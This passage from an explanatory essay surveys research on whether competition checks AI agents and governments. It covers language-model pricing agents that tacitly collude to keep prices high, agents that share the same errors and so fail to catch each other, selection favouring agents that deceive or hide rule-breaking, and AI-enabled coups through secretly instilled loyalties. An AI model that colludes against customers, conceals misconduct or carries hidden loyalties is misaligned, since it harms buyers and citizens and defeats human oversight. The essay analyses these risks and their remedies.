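| Five patient agents | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues give much smaller differences for the last three rows (36%, 11% and 3%) because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Under their own demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers are added, and the table uses these lower prices. The three agents charged $2.00, which is also what a single company that owned all three products would charge. Prices never settled with five sellers or with the Q-learning program, so the figures for those rows are averages of the lowest price in the final round.

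Differences in patience or information clearly weakened collusion but didn't eliminate it. Prices were also lower with four sellers than with three, which is encouraging because many markets have at least four. Differences in model size had no effect, apparently because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. But both models came from the same family, so this result provides little evidence about how models from different developers would behave together.

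When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, collusion was much less fragile. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. A patient agent and a short-sighted one still charged 36% more, and agents with unequal information charged 42% more. The patient pair's price of $2.31 was higher than the $1.92 a monopolist would have charged. Under the demand formula, sellers at that price earn only about 7% more than they would by competing, so customers lost far more than the sellers gained.

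Telling the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered prices to about $1.04 in most set-ups, barely above cost. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few companies would give that instruction, and a regulator would have trouble checking whether they had given it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market where collusion should be harder, because two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one made every sale. Most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost in this market, though some needed millions of rounds.

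Whether language models kept prices high depended on how the researchers set them up. Some agents chose a price every round after reading a full record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, and pairs of these agents kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds they chose how often to charge each of several possible prices. Pairs of these agents cut their prices almost to cost.

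Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered, using a less competitive market where the sellers' products differed. Prices fell most when they hid the rival's price and when they replaced the full record with a summary. Having the agent choose a mix of prices instead of a single price had little effect. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

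Agents with different set-ups could also keep prices up together. In some markets, one agent held its price high while the other, which couldn't see that price, learned from its own sales how far to undercut it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Customers paid prices above cost even though the agents had different information and never communicated.

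Companies may adopt such agents because they are profitable, even if the companies don't want to collude. Over 2,000 rounds, the agents that worked from summaries earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against four standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting them. But a well-informed rival can force a high price down. In one run, a fast-learning program stayed one or two price steps below a language model's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language model dropped its high price after about 200 rounds, and both prices fell.

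### A shop, its sellers and the shopper's agent

Agents in different roles may also fail to check each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online shop with six sellers and an AI agent that bought for customers. The shop ranked the products and could favour sellers that paid more. Sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The agent preferred products near the top of the list, as real shopping agents did in Allouah and colleagues' mock-shop experiments.

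Affonso ran the simulation 100 times for 20,000 rounds each and measured the quality of what customers got minus its price. When the shop ranked by quality and sellers didn't tailor their descriptions, the average was 0.303. When the shop and the sellers both learned to maximise their profit, it fell 37.1% to 0.191, although the shop and sellers never communicated.

When only the shop learned, customers lost 27%. When only the sellers learned, customers gained 9.6%, because better products had higher profit margins and their sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions. Together, these effects would add up to a loss of about 17%, less than half the loss when both learned. In a separate test, the sellers' efforts still helped customers when payment counted for two thirds of the ranking, but greatly harmed them when payment alone decided it.

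The name "vertical tacit collusion" is a little misleading, since the shop and the sellers are taking advantage of the same weakness in the agent. The simulated agent was a formula based on measurements of real models, and it could not learn. A real developer could correct its agent's preference for the top of the list, and would have a commercial reason to if customers noticed. Some harm would remain. The preference alone cost customers 29.4%, but a weakness for endorsement badges such as "Best Seller" cost them 22.1% even without it.

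All these experiments used artificial markets, but some evidence comes from real ones. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, whom Keppo and colleagues cite, studied German petrol stations and found that pricing software raised profit margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

Having different owners is not enough to keep agents' interests separate. But high prices are easy to cooperate on, because each agent can see whether the others are keeping theirs up and loses little if they stop. Agents that planned to seize people's property would have to divide it afterwards, and any of them might do better by warning the owners. Pricing experiments can't show whether agents would trust one another with that much at stake.

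### Agents that make the same mistakes

Suppose three agents check every payment, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of frauds will get past all three. But if one fraud in 20 uses a trick that fools every model, at least 5% will get through, and adding more agents won't lower that minimum.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

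Models from the same developer were more alike in the mistakes they made. But the more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they came from different developers. Shared training data may be one reason, since developers all draw heavily on the public internet. If the pattern continues as models improve, agents will make fewer mistakes, but other agents will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

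Test questions are only a rough guide to how well agents would police one another. Two models may give the same wrong answer about chemistry but differ in whether they notice a forged invoice. An agent may also be more likely to catch the forgery if it has different information, such as the bank's records as well as the invoice. A company that wants an independent check should therefore vary the evidence and the method as well as the developer, and keep some checks that don't use a language model.

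### What competition selects for

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to make AI agents selfish even if most people want helpful ones. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He points out that natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, even outside biology. AI systems vary, and developers build new ones from old ones. Hendrycks expects companies to copy the systems that help them win, which may be those that deceive rivals, gain influence or get round safety rules.

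A small, lasting advantage is enough for one kind of agent to become the majority. Suppose 1% of agents ignore inconvenient rules, and companies copy them 10% more often than the rest in each generation. They would be the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if companies replaced their agents every month.

But people can change which agents spread. If regulators or customers removed just over one in 11 of the rule-breaking agents in each generation, those agents would lose their advantage. Farmers have bred gentle cattle and sheepdogs for centuries by choosing which animals to keep. This works because farmers can see how their animals behave, but a company may not be able to tell which agents deceive. Selection could then favour agents that hide bad conduct over agents that behave well.

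In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the researcher Andrew Critch describes how AI systems could cause a disaster without deception or selfishness. In his scenario, companies gradually hand over their management to AI systems that do what their owners ask. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and grow faster than people can follow. They slowly use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No single system causes the disaster, and any company that stopped alone would lose business.

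Rival agents would do little to prevent this. A mining company's agent will stop another company from stealing its ore, but it has no reason to object when the other company pollutes a river that neither of them uses. But Critch's scenario assumes that governments fail to act for years while the damage grows, and it comes with no estimate of how likely it is. People have often limited pollution by law, but usually after the harm had become obvious.

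### How people already break up cartels

Human sellers collude too, and governments, courts and buyers have ways to stop them. One way is to give conspirators a reason to betray each other. In the United States, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. But if an agent has learned by itself to keep prices high, its owner may not know about it and so may have nothing to confess.

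American antitrust law has the same gap, because it punishes agreements between sellers but not sellers who merely behave alike. An agreement is still illegal if software carries it out. In 2015 a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers, using algorithms written for that purpose. But in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because they had not pooled confidential information through it.

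Governments have begun to target the information that makes collusion easier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department accused it of using competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use such data to set current rents and may train its models only on data at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent couldn't see the other's, which they take as support for this approach. The approach would be much harder to apply to online shops, because their prices are public.

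Some states have gone further. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing software in any industry if competitors share it and it uses competitors' data. The law also makes it easier for customers to sue. But it still requires an agreement or coercion, so it may not cover separate agents that learn to keep prices high by watching one another.

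Buyers can act against collusion without waiting for proof that sellers have agreed to it. A company that invites sealed bids and never publishes the losing ones makes it harder for sellers to notice that someone has undercut them. An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by showing customers the cheapest sellers first. Justin Johnson and colleagues found in 2023 that such rules can break up collusion between pricing programs. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may prefer high prices, which would give it less reason to adopt these rules.

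## Does competition restrain governments, and would it if AI did the work?

Most remedies for colluding agents, from antitrust suits to limits on pricing software, rely on a government that wants to protect people. But governments can waste people's money, take their property or ignore them. Fear of losing residents, capital or votes may restrain a government, but only if it needs them. Today's governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and AI may reduce that need.

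### Choosing where to live

People who want a new park have a reason to understate how much they want it, because they hope their neighbours will pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, the economist Charles Tiebout (1956) argued that people reveal what they really want when they choose a town, much as they do when they buy something. Parents may accept high taxes for good schools, and a golfer may prefer a suburb with a municipal course.

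Tiebout made seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town charges and provides.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.
6. Each town has a best size. For example, one whose residents want 500 yards of beach for every 13,000 people can't double its population if it has only 600 yards.
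7. Towns below their best size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to shed them.

He knew that real people pay to move and don't know everything, and that poor policing in one town can harm the next. The towns in his model keep their taxes and services fixed rather than trying to please anyone, and people sort themselves among them. The towns need no foresight for this, much as Alchian's surviving firms needed none.

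Tiebout's article mentions only in a footnote the idea that residents discipline officials by moving away. He wrote that a city manager whose taxes are higher than those of similar towns will soon be out of a job, and that the public can easily compare the figures. Later economists gave the idea more weight, and *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) describes their argument that competition drives out wasteful or greedy local governments just as it drives out inefficient firms.

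*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* used a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a small group of well-informed movers may put enough pressure on towns to benefit everybody. This is the same argument as the one about a few alert customers, and it has the same weakness. A town that wants well-paid newcomers has a reason to improve its schools, but much less reason to improve its homeless shelter.

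### Rulers who fear losing wealth or votes

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan started from the pessimistic assumption that governments collect as much tax as they can. If people and capital can move among many jurisdictions, no jurisdiction can charge much more than its services are worth plus the cost of leaving. Brennan and Buchanan therefore expected governments to take less in total where taxation is local, unless local governments collude by having the central government collect a uniform tax and share it out. Wallace Oates tested this in 1985 and found no clear link between decentralised taxation and smaller government among American states or among countries.

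A government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Weingast (1995) argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that federalism helps, because a region that seizes or over-regulates wealth will lose it to other regions. In eighteenth-century England, for instance, new industries could set up where local officials didn't enforce the old restrictions on trade. Weingast also credits federalism with the rise of the American economy in the nineteenth century and with China's growth in the fifteen years before he wrote.

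Voters can replace a government without moving elsewhere. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), defined democracy as a system in which politicians win power through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". But unlike a shopper, who gets a better product by comparing carefully, a voter who compares parties carefully gets the same government as everyone else. Schumpeter thought this was why people reason less carefully about politics than about their own affairs.

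### Comparing taxes with the state next door

Voters can get some information with little effort by looking at neighbouring states. Suppose four governors in five are honest and the rest waste $100 per taxpayer. Suppose also that in one year out of five, the cost of public services rises by $100 per taxpayer in two neighbouring states.

If voters see only that their own tax has gone up by $100, there is a 50% chance that their governor is honest, because an honest governor with higher costs (0.8 × 0.2) is as likely as a wasteful one with normal costs (0.2 × 0.8). If the tax in the neighboring state has also gone up by $100, the chance rises to 80%. If the neighboring state's tax hasn't changed, costs can't have risen, so the governor must be wasteful.

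Besley and Case (1995), in *Incumbent behavior*, tested this idea, known to economists as yardstick competition, on American states. Their working paper, *Incumbent Behavior* (1992), covers 266 governors' elections between 1962 and 1989. Governors who had raised taxes were more likely to lose or retire, but the effect was smaller if neighbouring states had also raised taxes. An extra dollar of tax hurt a governor's chances about as much as a 25-cent fall in income per person.

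Governors seem to have considered neighboring states' taxes when setting their own. When neighboring states' taxes rose by a dollar, a state's own taxes rose by 10 to 15 cents in the main estimate and by 25 cents or more in others. Governors who were legally barred from running again raised taxes by about $7 per person, perhaps because they no longer faced reelection. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (1995), also by Besley and Case, found that term limits affected taxes and spending when a Democrat was in office, so the effect may not hold for all governors.

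Besley and Case argue that people moving between states can't explain their results. If those who disliked a tax rise had left, the remaining voters would have been more content and more likely to re-elect the governor. But they had no measure of service quality, so some of the governors who lost may have raised taxes for good reasons. Comparing states also works best for something as visible as a tax bill. Voters would find it much harder to compare how well two states prevent rare AI accidents.

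### When regions start unequal

A comparison between neighbours is fair only if they face similar conditions, and competition for investment has a related weakness. Some economists welcome this competition because they think it makes governments less wasteful, while others fear it leads to cuts in welfare and environmental protection. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, point out that both sides usually assume the competing regions are identical.

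In their model, a region's output is

*A* × *k*<sup>*α*</sup> × *I*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *k* is the capital that investors put there and *I* is what the government spends on infrastructure. Infrastructure includes anything that makes capital more productive, such as roads, education and reliable courts. *A* stands for advantages the government can't quickly change, such as location and natural resources. The government spends the rest of its money on things that don't attract investors, which could be parks or officials' perks.

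Letting capital move gives every government another reason to invest in infrastructure, because better infrastructure now attracts capital. But capital also leaves the regions with few advantages, and a new road is worth less where there are fewer businesses to use it. Under Cai and Treisman's formulas, a poor region spends less on infrastructure than it would if capital couldn't move when it keeps less than (1 − *α*)<sup>1/*α*</sup> of its capital. If *α* is one third, this is about 30%.

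The table applies their formulas with *α* and *β* both set to one third. Half the regions have better natural advantages, and every region starts with 100 units of capital.

| Productivity of the better regions | Capital left in a poor region | Change in a poor region's infrastructure spending | Change in a better region's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 100 | +84% | +84% |
| 1.5 times as high | 46 | +24% | +128% |
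| Twice as high | 22 | −13% | +145% |

Competition for capital disciplines all governments when the gap between regions is small, but a region that is far behind does better to stop competing. Cai and Treisman found signs of this in Russia, where capital could move fairly freely among 89 regions after 1991. Regions that began with better roads, schools, resources and locations later spent a larger share of their budgets on infrastructure and built better market institutions. Moscow and Samara competed hard for investors, while remote regions such as Tyva let their infrastructure run down. Cai and Treisman call this evidence only suggestive, because poor regions may have differed in other ways.

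Blouin, Ghosal and Mukand (2022) argue that the threat of sudden capital flight can improve how a country is run but can also "overdiscipline" its government, making it respond too much to investors.

### Keeping AI developers at home

An AI developer has the most bargaining power over a government before it builds anything. It can ask several states to bid for a data centre, and more than 30 American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Once the developer has spent billions on the building, it can't move it, although it can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Its researchers and models can move much more easily.

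In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving wouldn't help developers, because the bill covered any that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message he objected that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, so the warning about departures may not have been decisive. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure.

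Wiener's reply is strong for any government with a large market. A developer can avoid a rule on models trained in a jurisdiction by training them elsewhere, but it can avoid a rule on models sold there only by giving up those customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to what developers sell, yet the EU has delayed part of it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to protect Europe's competitiveness. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

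Competition for business was only one reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The same law added bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery, and the duties it postponed mostly concern systems for particular uses, such as hiring, rather than the training of frontier models. Still, the delay shows that when a government worries about losing companies, people with less bargaining power can lose out. Job applicants whose CVs go through AI software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections, and hardly any of them could have threatened to leave Europe over it.

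### When a government has to listen

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps through a new tax. The citizen can put up with it, leave or complain. Leaving includes emigrating, moving money abroad, working less or voting for the opposition. If the government ignores a complaint, the citizen can still leave or stay.

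Let *E* be what the citizen gets by leaving, *c* what the citizen loses by complaining, and *L* what the citizen's continued loyalty is worth to the government.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen puts up with it | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| The citizen leaves | *E* | 1 |
| The citizen complains and the government gives in | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| The government ignores the complaint and the citizen leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
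| The government ignores the complaint and the citizen stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

A citizen whose complaint fails will leave only if *E*, the payoff from leaving, is greater than 0. Otherwise the government can ignore the complaint and keep both the money and the citizen. If the citizen would leave, the government has to choose between keeping the citizen, worth *L*, and keeping the money, worth 1, so it gives in only if *L* is greater than 1. A complaint therefore succeeds only if the citizen's threat to leave is believable and the government depends on the citizen.

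Suppose *E* is 0.4, *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 3. The citizen complains and gets 0.8, because the government would rather have 3 than 1. If *L* falls to 0.5, the government would ignore a complaint, so the citizen leaves and gets 0.4. The citizen's prospects abroad are the same in both cases, but they restrain the government only when *L* is 3.

A government that can foresee all this doesn't take anything from such a citizen. The people with the most power may therefore rarely complain, which makes their influence hard to see. Silence can also come from a lack of power, because people who can't leave gain nothing in this game by complaining.

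A government's dependence on its citizens doesn't protect them if they can't leave. Clark and colleagues argue that East Germany's rulers built the Berlin Wall because they needed their citizens to keep the economy running. After that, citizens could no longer threaten to leave, so they lost most of their influence until Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989.

The game also explains why a government may treat people with mobile wealth better than everyone else. Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 looked after industries with advanced technology, whose skilled people could go elsewhere, and preyed on most other Mexicans. Clark and colleagues think a similar difference in mobility helps explain why the US government rescued banks faster than carmakers in 2008.

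However, the game probably understates the power of protest. In the game, a complaint harms the government equally whether or not it gives in, so the harm can't influence its choice. In reality, giving in may end a strike or a riot, which lets people who can't leave win concessions too.

### If governments no longer needed people's work

AI could weaken citizens without making it harder for them to leave. If machines did most of the work, a government could lose many of its residents and still collect taxes from the companies that owned the machines. In the game, *L* would fall for most people.

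*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, these institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose ways to correct them. This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks, as in Critch's scenario. Competition between states may speed up the process, because a government that keeps people in jobs that AI does better could fall behind its rivals.

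In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare such a country to one that gets its income from oil. They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then more senior staff. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would then have little financial reason to pay for people's schooling or health. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more valuable instead of replacing them, and they want countries to strengthen democratic institutions while people still have influence.

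A government might stop restraining itself before the change was complete. In a version of the game about taxes, Clark and colleagues let a government choose between a low tax every year and a high tax that it can collect once, before the taxpayer moves the money elsewhere. If *δ* is what a unit of revenue next year is worth today, the low tax is better when

*δ* ≥ 1 − (low rate / high rate).

With rates of 20% and 50%, *δ* has to be at least 0.6 for the government to choose the low tax, so a government with a *δ* of 0.9 would choose it. If there is also a chance *q* each year that AI makes this taxpayer's business worthless, the government should use *δ*(1 − *q*) in place of *δ*. For the same government, the high tax then becomes the better choice once *q* is above one third. So a ruler who expects to need people for only a few more years has less reason to treat them well now.

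Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train models to be loyal to that person, even after the army had bought them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers.

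Their remedies include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and rules that give several institutions access to the most capable systems. These rules work better if no developer is far ahead. Korinek and Vipra likewise argue that if a few companies controlled AI as capable as people, their market power would probably become political power, so competition policy could help prevent this as well as keep prices down.

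Having several developers would not restore ordinary people's influence, though. In the game, a government listens to those it depends on if they can also threaten to leave. A government that relied on AI for its revenue and its army would depend on developers, who could threaten to move, but it would no longer depend on most citizens.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money from oil, which takes few workers to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy off opponents, it pays for police and soldiers, and it can make a country rich without moving people into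 the industrial and service jobs where they learn to organise.

Countries with oil may differ from others in many ways that a comparison like this can't capture. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil, gas and minerals. Many of their estimates even suggested a small benefit for democracy.

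Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Many governments then took over their oil industries. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980 oil did make a move to democracy less likely. If they are right, the effect depends on how much of the oil money reaches the government. AI profits that stayed with private developers would not make a government independent of its taxpayers, though they might make the developers very powerful.

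Clark and colleagues similarly argue that the total amount of oil money matters less than its share of the budget. A government that gets $10 billion from oil still needs its taxpayers if it collects another $90 billion in taxes, but hardly needs them if it collects only $1 billion.

Whether a country becomes democratic before it becomes rich in resources seems to matter too. Norway, Canada and Britain were established democracies before they had large oil revenues, and they stayed democratic. In *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, Wiens (2013) uses a formal model to explain why rulers who face few limits before they come to rely on resource money have little reason to accept any afterwards. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic, but much less so for people in a dictatorship that could soon rely on AI.

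The comparison with oil may be too gloomy, because AI could make many goods cheap for everyone and, unlike oil, isn't a deposit in the ground that one ministry can control. Or it may be too hopeful, because oil doesn't replace workers. Oil-rich governments still need clerks, teachers and soldiers, and Norway's taxpayers still work. A government with capable AI might need none of these people, so we can't conclude from the record of oil-rich democracies that democracy would survive such a large change.

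### Votes, shares and courts

People don't need a job to vote, and the vote is part of what protects retirees. Alaska is a small test of this, because its state government has no income tax and relies largely on oil money and the investments it has made with that money. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from those investments since 1982.

In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Walker dropped out of the race for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full dividend. Lawmakers never fully restored it, but a government that hardly taxed its residents still had to worry about what they thought. But Alaska is part of a larger country, so its governor can't cancel elections and its residents can move to any other state.

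Votes protect people only while those who have the weapons respect the result. Courts have the same weakness, because judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems replaced those officials, a court's power would depend on whether the systems obeyed it or the ruler. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law even against their owner's orders. That would make them more dependable than soldiers in some coups, but only if someone outside the government could check how the developer had trained them.

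People could also keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that profit from AI. Tiebout's 1956 model assumed that everyone lives on dividends, which was its least realistic part at the time. If AI did the work and most people held such shares, they could live anywhere and take their spending with them, so towns would have reason to compete for them. People with neither shares nor a job would cost a town more than they paid in tax, so towns would have reason to keep them out.

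Owning shares gives people something a government wants, but the government can tax the shares heavily or seize them. Shares in foreign companies are somewhat safer, because the owners' own government can't seize the companies themselves. Norway invests its oil fund abroad, but the state owns the fund, so Norwegians control it only through their votes.

### Is AI replacing workers?

All of this matters much less if AI leaves most people in work. Some economists expect it to, because new technology has usually created new tasks as it removed old ones, and because people may still prefer a human nurse or teacher. People may also keep their jobs because, as Salib and Goldstein argue, AI may have more valuable work to do.

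The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that people are still needed. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an update to their research on American jobs, with a title that begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will replace junior staff first. But companies also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or after hiring too many, and a gap between groups doesn't show how many jobs AI has removed overall.

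Governments still rely heavily on workers too. Personal income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of the US government's revenue, and most of that comes from wages. No US government could afford to lose the country's workers soon, even if it cared little about them.

But people may not all lose their influence at once. Clark and colleagues point out that a government can depend on one group of citizens and not on another. If AI replaces junior office staff years before it replaces electricians and nurses, a government could neglect the office staff while it still had to bargain with the others. The junior office staff would then need the electricians and nurses, whose own jobs still looked safe, to vote with them.
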